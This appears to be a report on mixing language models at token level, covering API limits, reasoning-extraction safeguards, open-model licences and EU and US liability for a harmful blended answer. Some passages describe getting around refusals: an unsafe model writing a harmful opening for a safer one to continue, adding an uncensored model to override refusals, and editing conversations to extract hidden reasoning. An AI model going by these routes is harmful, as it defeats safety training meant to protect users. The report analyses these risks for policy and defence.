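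Some of OpenAI's strongest models don't provide token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove the settings for token probabilities and temperature unless they turn reasoning off. Customers can turn it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Documented features can also fail. In one customer's tests of GPT-5.2, posted in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, requesting two or more alternatives per token produced a server error.

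Anthropic offers less token-level access. Its API accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the settings for token probabilities, logit bias and the random seed as ignored. The compatibility layer drops most unsupported settings without an error message, so an integrator who tried to strengthen Claude's refusals with a logit bias would get ordinary text back, with no sign that the bias had not been applied.

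Earlier Claude models allowed prefilling. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Opus 4.6 dropped it in February 2026, and that Claude Fable 5, released in June, returns an error if a customer tries to prefill a response. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends system prompt instructions instead, which let a customer ask for a certain kind of opening but not supply the actual tokens.

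Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* explains how customers of its Vertex AI cloud service could get the probabilities of up to 20 alternatives per token. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why these models returned none, and a reply confirmed that this was intended for all 3.X models. Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned probabilities, but in September 2026 Google limited the 2.5 models to customers already using those models. For Gemini 4, Google instructs customers to remove prefilled turns. Its migration guide doesn't mention token probabilities.

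The developers have also withdrawn control over random sampling. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1, and Gemini 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature the customer sets, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. An investigator therefore can't run one of these models alone at temperature zero to check whether it caused a harmful output.

### Which mixing methods the limits rule out

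For averaging, losing prefilling matters more than losing access to probabilities. Picking a model at random for each token has the same effect as averaging, so an integrator could average models without their probabilities, as long as each model could continue the shared text by one token. A closed model without prefilling can't be used this way.

| Method | What it needs | Closed models with the limits above |
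|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging by random picks | One token at a time from each member, continuing the shared text | Ruled out by the loss of prefilling |
| Logit averaging | Every member's logits for the whole vocabulary | Ruled out |
| Proxy-tuning of a closed model | A new bias for every token | At most one fixed bias for the whole reply |
| A closed model as AlignBeam's anchor | Its 50 likeliest tokens at each guided step | Ruled out; OpenAI's limit is 20 even where it returns any |
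| Consensus sampling | Each model's probability for a response that another model wrote | Ruled out |
| Choosing or judging finished answers | Text only | Possible |

Consensus sampling does not work even with the OpenAI models that still return probabilities. The method requires a model to score finished text from another model, but the API only returns probabilities for tokens the model has just generated.

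A fixed bias is a poor substitute for steering because it applies equally at every position. If an integrator adds 5 to the logit of "Sorry" to encourage refusals, a token that would normally have a 0.01% probability in the middle of an answer rises to about 1.5%. Over 500 tokens, "Sorry" would appear about seven times where it makes no sense. Proxy-tuning avoids this because its small models produce a different shift for each token, but the integrator would then have to send a new request for every token and have the model continue from the last one.

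A clumsy workaround for the loss of prefilling is to paste the unfinished reply into the user's message and ask for the next word. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 writes half the tokens of a 500-token reply this way, after a 200-token prompt. Each of its 250 requests must include the text so far, for a total of roughly 112,000 input tokens. At the November 2026 price of $8 per million, that costs about 90 cents without caching, compared with about 2 cents for the visible text if Claude wrote the whole reply in one request. The model also reasons before each answer, which adds to the cost.

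The workaround also differs from prefilling because Claude would treat the partial answer as something the user had supplied, and might comment on it or refuse to continue. This could be good for safety, because removing prefilling closes the most direct way for another model's harmful opening to draw a closed model into a harmful answer. It also makes laboratory results on mixing open models weak evidence of what would happen with Claude or Gemini in the same role.

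One OpenAI feature comes close to speculative decoding across developers. A customer can send a predicted answer with the request, for example the existing text of a file that needs a small edit. The reply comes back faster when the model's tokens match the prediction. Another company's model could write that prediction and act as the draft model. OpenAI's model would still determine the output, so its safety policy should govern the reply.

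### Hidden reasoning and distillation

Mixing can also happen inside a model's reasoning, as in FutureBridge. This can't work with recent Claude models, because Anthropic never returns their raw reasoning. The API returns it encrypted in thinking blocks, which the customer sends back with the next message so that Claude has the full context.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a further restriction from autumn 2026. The API checks whether the system prompt, tools and messages before a thinking block are unchanged since Claude produced that block. If any of them has changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to have the affected blocks removed. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On four slightly older models, including Opus 5.5, it applies only to accounts created since August 31, 2026.

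The purpose is to prevent distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's outputs. A customer could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, then train a model on it. Anthropic argues that models trained this way can gain capabilities without the safeguards that go with them.

The check allows systems that combine finished messages. An integrator could show the user a blended answer, keep it in the conversation and ask Claude for the next one, because nothing before an existing thinking block would have changed. The request would fail only if the integrator later rewrote an earlier turn. Passing the reasoning to a partner is harder because, on several of these models, a thinking block works only in the account that created it or in a linked one. A conversation that moves from Fable 5.2 to most other Claude models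 also loses Fable's thinking blocks.

Trying to extract a model's reasoning by unsupported means can breach the provider's terms. Since June 2026, Claude Fable 5 has had a separate refusal category, "reasoning_extraction", for requests that Anthropic blocks under its terms against reverse engineering or duplicating model outputs. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, warns customers that extracting raw reasoning except through the official summary setting may violate its use policy and lead to suspension.

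### Do the terms forbid blending?

All three companies also restrict the use of their services to build competitors. In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for the Gemini API. Anthropic's rule was broader and covered building a competing product or service, including by training competing models. None of these clauses mentioned combining models at run time. All three companies revise their terms, so an integrator has to check the current wording.

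An integrator might blend a closed model's tokens with an open model's and save nothing. Whether this breaks a rule against developing competing models depends on whether the combination counts as a model. It produces a next-token distribution, as a language model does, and the integrator may sell it under a single name. But no weights have changed, and switching off the closed model leaves the integrator with the same open model as before, so it seems a stretch to call this developing a model.

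Anthropic's broader wording makes the mixing method less important. A general-purpose chatbot built partly on Claude might count as a competing product whether it blends tokens, chooses among finished answers or passes on Claude's replies. A tool for checking building permits probably wouldn't count, even if it blended every token.

The answer changes when an integrator trains on a closed model's output. If the integrator uses that output to train a router that contributes its own logits, as FusionRoute's does, the integrator has used it to develop a language model. Whether the router competes with the closed model is a separate question. The clearest violation would be to save the blended replies and train a single replacement model on them. The fact that the closed model supplied only half the tokens would be a weak defence.

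The aims behind the restrictions are also broader than their wording. Anthropic says it worries that capabilities will spread without safeguards. Mixing models at run time can have the same effect while the system runs, because an unsafe model can write the opening and leave a more capable one to continue. The removal of prefilling does more to prevent this than a clause about competing models.

If an integrator violates the terms, the developer can cut off access, which may affect all the integrator's customers. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced user profiles, which identify the end customer behind a request so that Anthropic can restrict that customer instead of the integrator's whole organisation. But Anthropic sees only the requests and replies that pass through its own API, not the blended text that the user receives, so it might restrict a customer without knowing what the other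 models contributed.

### What open licences require

Because closed APIs rule out most of these methods, token-level systems mainly use downloadable models. Their licences differ a great deal, sometimes between two versions of the same model:

| | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Meta's own community licence | Google's Gemma terms | Apache 2.0 |
| Use policy | Yes | Yes | No |
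| Offering the model as a hosted service | Must display "Built with Llama" | Counts as distribution; users must accept the use restrictions | No special duty |
| Training another model on its outputs | Allowed, but if released, the new model's name must begin with "Llama" | Allowed, but the new model may fall under the Gemma terms | Allowed |

Llama 4's licence has two further limits. A company needs separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out. More importantly for small integrators, the use policy doesn't license multimodal models, which process images as well as text, to individuals living in the European Union or companies with their main place of business there. Both Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, Scout and Maverick, are multimodal, so a firm based in Lyon has no right to run them in a mixed system, even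 if it uses them only for text. The restriction doesn't cover end users, so a firm based in Toronto can run them and serve customers in Lyon.

Older Llama versions carry an additional risk because, until version 3.1 was released in July 2024, Meta prohibited using Llama or its outputs to improve any other large language model. When Yu and colleagues combined Llama-3-70B with Qwen2-72B, they probably didn't improve Qwen2 in the sense Meta had in mind, because Qwen2's weights stayed the same, but the wording was loose enough to argue that they did.

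Gemma's terms have changed even more. Gemma 3's terms let Google restrict any use that it believes violates them. Gemma 4, which Google added to its API in April 2026, has the standard Apache 2.0 licence. This allows any use and mainly requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the licence and keep existing notices.

Chinese developers have often used permissive licences too. Alibaba released its open Qwen3 models under Apache 2.0 in 2025, and DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence. Moonshot added one condition to the MIT licence for Kimi K2. Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display "Kimi K2".

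These terms apply to particular releases, not necessarily to a whole family or to later versions. Most of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models have the Apache licence, but the 3-billion-parameter version, which Chawla and colleagues used as AlignBeam's standard anchor, came with a research licence that excludes commercial use. An integrator that copied the published method exactly in a commercial product could breach the licence of the model it had added for safety.

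Uploading a fine-tuned version of Llama 4 with an "MIT" label doesn't remove Meta's conditions. The integrator therefore has to trace each member back to the model it started from and read that model's licence.

### A service that averages three open models

Suppose a company in Toronto runs Llama 4 Scout, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 on its own machines. It averages their probabilities with equal weights and sells access to the resulting chatbot. Customers receive text and never get a copy of any model. Several duties clearly apply:

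- The company has to display "Built with Llama" on its website, in the product or in the documentation, because the service contains a Llama model.
- It has to follow both Meta's and Google's use policies.
- It has to make Google's use restrictions an enforceable part of its agreement with customers and give them a copy of the Gemma terms, because those terms treat a hosted service as distribution.

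Qwen3's Apache licence adds almost nothing here, since its main duties begin when somebody hands over a copy.

The notice requirements do not depend on each model's weight in the mix. The company would still have to display the Llama notice if it cut Llama's weight from one third to 1%, or if Llama only drafted tokens for strict speculative decoding, where the draft model has no effect on the wording. Qwen3 could have 98% of the weight without being named anywhere in the product. The required notices are therefore a poor guide to whose safety policy a customer encounters.

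The rules on what the company may call its chatbot are less clear. Meta's licence requires anyone who uses Llama or its outputs to create or improve an AI model, and then makes that model available, to begin its name with "Llama". If the average of the three models is itself an AI model, calling it "Maple Chat" would breach the licence, and the company would need a name like "Llama Maple Chat". The licence's examples are training and fine-tuning, which suggests that Meta meant a lasting change to some model's weights. But it also covers models that Llama was used to "otherwise improve", and the company may well advertise that the combination performs better than each model alone. A cautious company could ask Meta or replace Llama with an Apache-licensed model.

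The company probably doesn't have to give customers a copy of Meta's licence, though this is also open to argument. The duty applies only if customers receive the Llama materials, and here they never do. If the company sold the whole system as a package to install on customers' own computers, it clearly would have to include the licence. It would also have to meet Apache's notice requirements for Qwen3.

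### Does steering by logits make a derivative?

The Gemma 3 terms cover both Gemma and its "Model Derivatives". These include modifications of Gemma, works based on it, and any other machine-learning model made to perform similarly by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, operations or outputs, for example through distillation. Gemma's outputs alone don't count as derivatives.

Averaging fits this definition badly, because each model keeps its own weights and nobody is trying to make Qwen3 perform like Gemma. Proxy-tuning comes closer. If an integrator steers Llama 4 with the logit difference between a small tuned Gemma 3 model and its untuned version, the purpose is to make Llama behave as if it had received Gemma's tuning, and the software does this by transferring a pattern in Gemma's outputs.

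The main counterargument is that the definition requires the creation of a model, while steering is applied anew at every token and leaves Llama unchanged. A lawyer for Google could reply that the large model and the steering pair together form one new model, wherever the numbers are stored. The counterargument seems stronger for a system that calculates everything at run time. It would fail if the integrator trained Llama on the steered replies, because the tuning would then be in Llama's weights.

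Whether a router is a derivative of Gemma matters little for a hosted service, because running Gemma as part of the service already triggers the Gemma terms. It matters more if an integrator uses Gemma as an expert while training a FusionRoute-style router, then sells the router without Gemma. The router learned partly from how Gemma's probabilities compared with those of the other experts. But it is doubtful that the router was meant to "perform similarly" to Gemma, since its training concentrated on correcting the experts where they were weak. Buyers inherit Google's use restrictions only if the router is a derivative.

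### Why a use policy doesn't make the system safe

Meta's and Google's use policies prohibit uses such as planning violence or generating malicious code. Whoever runs the model promises to follow the policy, but the model's tendency to refuse such requests comes from its training, so a policy can cover a model that doesn't refuse them. For example, the same Llama 4 policy covers the chat version, which has safety training, and the base version, which doesn't.

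An integrator could accept both developers' policies, pass them on to every customer and still run an unsafe system, like the constructed pair of models that are safe alone but unsafe when mixed. The licences do not require the integrator to test the combination before launch.

Both policies prohibit deliberately getting around safety measures. This would plausibly cover an integrator who added an uncensored model to override Llama's refusals. The prohibition is much harder to apply to an integrator who averaged two models that refuse harmful requests, aiming to improve maths scores, and weakened the refusals by accident. Whether the integrator breached the licence depends largely on intent, even though the output might be equally harmful in both cases.

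The policies can also conflict with each other or with the members' training. Suppose Google's policy allows a certain kind of medical question, Meta's forbids unlicensed medical advice, and Qwen3 has no policy. The integrator has to follow the strictest policy for the whole service, because it can't assign parts of a blended sentence to different licences. But the averaged output may still contain an answer to the question if Gemma and Qwen3 together outweigh Llama. To comply with Meta's policy, the integrator would need to filter the finished text or change how much weight each model gets.

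### Listing what is in the system

A customer who sees only "Built with Llama" can't find out any of this. Software companies can already record a product's components in a machine-readable list called a software bill of materials. Two common formats for these lists now cover AI models too. CycloneDX added machine-learning components in 2023, and SPDX added an AI profile in 2024. An integrator can record each model's exact version, supplier and licence in either format, and a program can then search the list for conflicts, such as a research-only anchor in a commercial product.

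A list of the component models isn't enough to document a mixed system. If two models refuse at different points, using one of them for each whole reply is safe but mixing them at each token is not, and the list would be the same in both cases. The list would also need to include the combination rule, the weights, any thresholds and each model's role, for example whether a small Gemma model is an equal partner, an anchor or half of a steering pair. Many of these fields also belong in the log for each reply, so an integrator could publish the fixed settings once and refer to them from the log.

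Model cards could supply the missing safety information. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed these short documents in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses, test results and limitations. Developers normally test a model on answers it writes entirely by itself. An integrator would also need to know how often the model continues a harmful answer after another model has written the first five or twenty tokens, how it usually words a refusal, and which chat template and end-of-text tokens it expects. The developer can determine all of this without knowing which models will be combined with its own.

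The integrator would still need a card for the combination, with test results for the exact mixing rule and mixing weights in use. Changing the mixing weights alone can reverse the answer, as in the pill example, so earlier test results would describe a different system even if every model and licence on the component list stayed the same.

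## Who answers in law for a mixed output

Suppose a company in Vienna launches a health chatbot in January 2027. It runs two downloaded models on its own machines and averages their next-token probabilities with equal weights. Developer A is a business that sells licences to its model, and Developer B is a non-profit institute that gives its model away. A user in Austria asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood thinner. The chatbot says she can, and she ends up in hospital with internal bleeding.

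Both developers then test their models on her question. Each model alone gives the dangerous answer about once in a hundred tries and otherwise tells her to ask a pharmacist. The blend gives the dangerous answer about once in four tries, because the two models refuse at different points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model would almost certainly have refused.

How much that helps the developers depends on the law in question. The EU's AI Act sets duties that companies owe to regulators but doesn't compensate anybody. Product liability law determines whether the user gets money and from whom.

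### What the AI Act requires of each company

The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built on them. The provider of a general-purpose AI model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) to train. Models with about a billion parameters typically take that much computation to train, so most models in the mixing experiments would probably qualify.

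According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model provider has to:

- keep technical documentation for regulators
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits
- adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere.

A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

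Developers of open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative, if the models are free of charge. Developer A sells licences, so it has to tell the Vienna company about its model's limits, but Developer B doesn't have to. Integrators may therefore be entitled to the least information about the models that are easiest to mix.

These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The amendments that took effect in July 2026 did not postpone any of this, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out.

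As the provider of an AI system, the Vienna company has to tell users that they are dealing with a machine and mark the generated text in a way that software can detect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking, but newer ones have to carry it from the start. The company can't simply rely on the model developers' watermarks, because they may not survive the averaging.

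Heavier duties will apply to high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The later date would apply to the health chatbot if it counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment.

If the system were high-risk, the company would also have a stronger claim to information. Under Article 25, in the amended text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models, so Developer B would need a written agreement with the Vienna company. It isn't clear how that would work for a model that anybody can download without contacting B, or whether an ordinary licence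 would be enough.

For a mixed system, the agreement should cover how often the model continues a dangerous answer that another model has begun.

### When a blend counts as a new model

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that changes somebody else's model becomes a model provider itself if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicative criterion is that the change uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

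If Developer A used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴ FLOP. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Vienna company did no training, so its training compute is zero. Even an integrator that trained a router would normally stay far below the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training a router of the same size on a billion tokens would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 1/5,000 of the threshold.

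The threshold fits fine-tuning better than mixing. The Commission chose it because large amounts of extra training usually change a model's behaviour substantially. Mixing can do that without any training, as it did when dangerous answers rose from one in a hundred to one in four. The guidelines are not binding and call for a case-by-case assessment, so a regulator could still argue that the blend's capabilities or risks differ significantly from those of either model. That argument seems weak for a small health chatbot. It would be stronger if the blend could do something dangerous that neither model could do alone.

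A regulator could also skip the rule on modification and treat the blend as a model that the company developed, since the blend can handle many tasks and carries the company's name. However, the guidelines describe a company that builds a model into a product as a possible provider of the system, while the original developer remains the provider of the model. That description fits the Vienna company better. It would fit less well if the company sold API access to the blend, so that other businesses could build on it as they would on any model.

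If the company did become a provider by modifying a model, its duties would cover only the modification. The company used no new training data, so it would have almost nothing to put in a copyright policy or a data summary, but it would still have to document the combination rule and the weights. Its duties would be heavier if one member had systemic risk, because the modified model would then count as having systemic risk too.

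Supervision is divided as well. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) makes the Commission's AI Office solely responsible for supervising systems built on general-purpose models if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system. The rule has exceptions, including for some regulated sectors. If Developer A had blended two of its own models, the AI Office would normally have supervised everything. In the Vienna case, the AI Office supervises the two models and an Austrian authority supervises the chatbot. Only the Austrian authority would have a reason to test the blend, but the documentation on the models goes to the AI Office. Either authority might find nothing wrong in its own area.

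### The integrator as manufacturer

The user's claim for compensation falls under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so it covers a chatbot launched in January 2027. An older chatbot remains under the 1985 directive unless someone changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

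The new directive explicitly makes software a product, including software that customers use only over the internet. A provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Liability doesn't depend on fault, but the user has to prove that the chatbot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

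The manufacturer is also liable for any defective component it built into the product. The user can therefore sue the Vienna company without knowing how many models it runs or which one supplied the word "Yes". If the company answers that each model would have refused alone, it weakens its own position by showing that the danger came from the combination, which it designed.

The company could argue that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover, which is a defence under the directive. But a few hundred test questions would have revealed a dangerous answer that comes up a quarter of the time, so the defence would probably fail. Warning users that "answers may be wrong" wouldn't be enough either, because a warning doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe.

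A better argument is that bad advice isn't a product defect. According to the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, information is not a product, and the European Union gives media files and e-books as examples. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided *VI v Krone*, an Austrian case about a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product under the 1985 directive, because the advice was a service separate from the printed paper.

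The Vienna company could argue that its chatbot, like the newspaper, only gave advice. The user could reply that a newspaper prints what somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot produces its advice by running, and that the new directive covers damage caused by running software. The directive also makes a manufacturer liable for harmful behaviour that a product develops unexpectedly. The user seems to have the better argument, particularly if the product is sold to answer health questions, but the Court of Justice would have to decide.

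The directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, damage to private property, and loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. If the blend had given the user ruinous investment advice or falsely accused her of a crime, she would currently have to rely on national law on fault and contract. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make some of those claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while the centre-right opposed new rules.

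### When a developer is liable too

A developer can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, but only if the component itself is defective and makes the product defective. On its own, each model in the Vienna case gives the dangerous answer about 1% of the time. A court might consider even that rate too high for a health product, but the rate doesn't explain why the blend did so much worse.

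The user has a stronger argument that Developer A's model is defective because it continues dangerous answers begun by another model. Courts have to consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with the one in question. Research on refusals that depend on an answer's opening words has been public since 2024, so A could have known about the weakness. But the public probably doesn't expect a model to stay safe when another model supplies half the words, and A may have described its model as suitable only for writing complete answers.

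Developer A also has a specific defence, because a component maker isn't liable if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product. The developers' claim that their models would have refused alone fits this defence, and the test results support the claim. The defence would be much weaker for a model like Model B in the tracing example, which was already unsafe before mixing because it gives the dangerous answer 57% of the time by itself.

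Developer B probably doesn't need the defence. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and supply by a non-profit normally doesn't count as commercial. The Vienna company remains liable for a defect in B's model because it built the model into a commercial product.

Companies that release models for free are harder to classify. A free product can still be part of a commercial activity, for example if the supplier wants users' personal data in return. A company might also release a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service. The exemption is also meant for software that users may freely use, modify and redistribute. An Apache-licensed model fits that description more easily than Llama 4, whose license has restrictions. Courts will also have to decide what "open source" means for a model whose weights are public but whose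 training data is secret.

If a court found both the Vienna company and Developer A liable for the same injury, the user could collect the full damages from either. If she were awarded €40,000, she could collect all of it from the Vienna company, which could then ask A for a contribution under national law. The two companies might argue for years about their shares, but she wouldn't have to wait for the result.

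Contracts between the companies can't reduce what an injured person is owed, but a licence that disclaims all liability may still affect how the companies divide the cost. The directive lets an integrator waive its claims against a small software supplier in advance, so a start-up could sell an anchor model without the risk that its customer later demands repayment.

### Proving a defect inside a blend

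The user has only a screenshot of the answer and her medical records. If these make her claim plausible, the court can order the Vienna company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include its log of token probabilities, its test results and the weights it chose. The court can also protect trade secrets and require the company to present evidence, such as a table of probabilities, in an understandable form.

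If the company refuses to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The company can try to rebut that presumption, but it would need evidence to do so.

The disclosure rule is less helpful if the company never kept a log. However, the court must presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the user to prove one and she shows that one is likely. The same applies to the causal link. She could ask an expert to put her question to the chatbot a hundred times. About 25 dangerous answers would make a defect very likely, and the expert wouldn't have to examine either model. The company would have no record to show that its system had worked properly that day.

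A claim against Developer A is harder because the user would have to show a defect in A's model specifically, and the chatbot's answers alone don't reveal that. She would probably need the Vienna company's log. The company has a reason to provide it if the log suggests that A's model was at fault, but a reason to resist if it shows that the company never tested the blend.

### If the national law isn't ready

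EU directives require governments to change national law, and one private party normally can't sue another directly under a directive. Member states have to implement this directive by 9 December 2026, and Austria was late. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that public consultation on an Austrian bill had ended on 12 November but the government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

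If Austria still has no new law in January 2027, the user will have to sue under its existing law, which implements the 1985 directive. Austrian judges would have to interpret that law in line with the new directive as far as its wording allows. They might well accept that software is a product, since the old definition is vague on the point. They would find it harder to read detailed new rules into the old law, such as the presumption against a defendant that withholds evidence. If the user lost for that reason, she might have a claim against the Austrian state for failing to implement the new directive, but that would mean a second lawsuit.

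The two developers would face the same uncertainty. A company that sells one chatbot across the EU could face different rules of evidence in different countries for some time, even though the directive is meant to make those rules uniform.

### Negligence and component suppliers in the United States

If the same chatbot injured a user in California, she would probably sue for negligence and for a defective product. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. Judge Learned Hand's well-known 1947 formula for reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose testing the blend would have cost $20,000, and skipping the test created a 5% chance of a $1 million injury. The expected harm is $50,000, so a reasonable company would have run the test.

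The developers are in a better position. Under the American Law Institute's influential 1998 restatement of product liability law, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into a product that became defective as a result. California's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), a case about asbestos parts used with a company's pumps and valves. The court held that a manufacturer generally isn't liable for another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it helped create the harmful combined use.

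Sending engineers to help the integrator choose its weights would be much more like helping to create a particular combination than publishing a model for anyone to download. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida allowed a claim against Google as a component manufacturer to proceed in May 2025. The plaintiff alleged that Google had contributed to the language model behind the Character.AI chatbot. The court considered only whether the allegations were sufficient, and the chatbot didn't mix rival companies' models. Still, the decision suggests that a developer's involvement in building the product may matter more than its share of the tokens.

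Some defendants may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, argue that immunity and liability depend on how a system produces its text. A chatbot resembles a host more when it only quotes web pages than when it composes new sentences. They oppose both blanket immunity for AI and broad liability.

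Averaging seems to leave little room for immunity under Section 230, which doesn't protect anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. The integrator could argue that the words came from other companies' models, but it selected every word by its own rule, and neither model alone was likely to give the full answer. A developer might have a better case that it didn't create the answer, but it would first have to show that a law written for online services covers it.

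### Why the unknown-culprit cases don't fit

American courts have developed special rules for cases where several parties acted wrongly and nobody can tell which of them caused the injury. Most mixed systems raise a different problem, although these rules look promising for them.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held each hunter responsible for the whole injury unless that hunter could prove he hadn't caused it. Otherwise, both would have escaped liability, although both had been careless and one had hit him.

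The Vienna-style blend differs from *Summers* in two ways. Both models contributed to the answer, so there is no single hidden cause to identify. It also isn't clear that either developer was careless, while both hunters in *Summers* had fired toward a person. The user's difficulty is showing that a developer acted wrongly, and shifting the burden of proof on causation doesn't help her do that.

*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that many companies made from the same formula and sold for use by pregnant women. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later and could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each company had to pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills.

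A model's share of the tokens doesn't measure how much danger it added, so it isn't equivalent to a company's market share in *Sindell*. Market share there stood in for the probability that a company had supplied the pills, which were interchangeable, unlike two models with different safety training. A court that held the developer of Model A in the tracing example liable in proportion to its 42% token share would penalise that developer for making the system safer than Model B alone.

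Both rules could still be useful for some systems:

| What happened | Closest rule | Who would probably answer |
|---|---|---|
| Each model refuses alone, but the blend doesn't | Ordinary negligence; component suppliers | The integrator, and a developer that helped design the blend |
| One model is dangerous alone | Defective component | The integrator and that model's developer |
| A router sent the question to one of two carelessly made models, and no log exists | *Summers* | Both developers, unless one can clear itself, and possibly the integrator |
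| Many companies offered the same unsafe blend, and the user can't tell which one she used | *Sindell* | Each company, by its share of the market |

American law also recognizes liability for acting in concert, which applies if the parties pursued a common plan or one knowingly gave substantial help to another's wrongdoing. Developers whose models are blended usually don't act together, even though the output combines their models at every token. Developer A may never have heard of the Vienna company. An agreement between two developers to build a joint product would come closer to meeting the rule, as would continued support for an integrator that the developer knew was removing refusals.

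The ordinary rules on causation are enough for most mixtures. A court would ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Removing either model from the blend cuts the chance of the dangerous answer from 25% to 1%, so each model was probably a cause. If each model instead gave the answer 90% of the time alone, removing one would make little difference, and both developers could claim that their model hadn't mattered. California courts deal with this by asking whether each model was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Proving causation doesn't establish that anyone was careless.

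California's rules for dividing damages are also less favourable to the user than the EU's. In a negligence case, each liable defendant can owe the full economic loss, such as hospital bills, but compensation for pain and suffering only in proportion to its share of the fault. Suppose the user has $200,000 in bills and $300,000 in pain and suffering, and a jury assigns 70% of the fault to the integrator and 30% to a developer. If the integrator is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay the $200,000 in bills plus $90,000 for pain and suffering, and the user loses the remaining $210,000.

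### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 don't settle who answers for a mixed output. SB 53 applies to a developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only if the developer and its affiliates also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. An integrator that only combines finished models hasn't trained one, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it, even if the combination is dangerous.

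The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are also aimed at large frontier developers. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. A company that only combines models therefore seems to fall outside all three laws. However, a large developer that mixed its own frontier model with a rival's would still have its duties for its own model.

The California law also concerns catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It leaves enforcement of its safety duties to the state's attorney general, so a single user with internal bleeding couldn't sue under it. But it requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. If a developer never ran tests that it promised in its framework, the user's lawyer could use the framework as evidence of carelessness.

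### Should the integrator or the developer answer?

Holding the integrator responsible puts the cost on the company best able to prevent this kind of harm. The Vienna company chose the two models, set the weights and could test the blend before anybody else used it. It also earns the money from the chatbot and can buy insurance.

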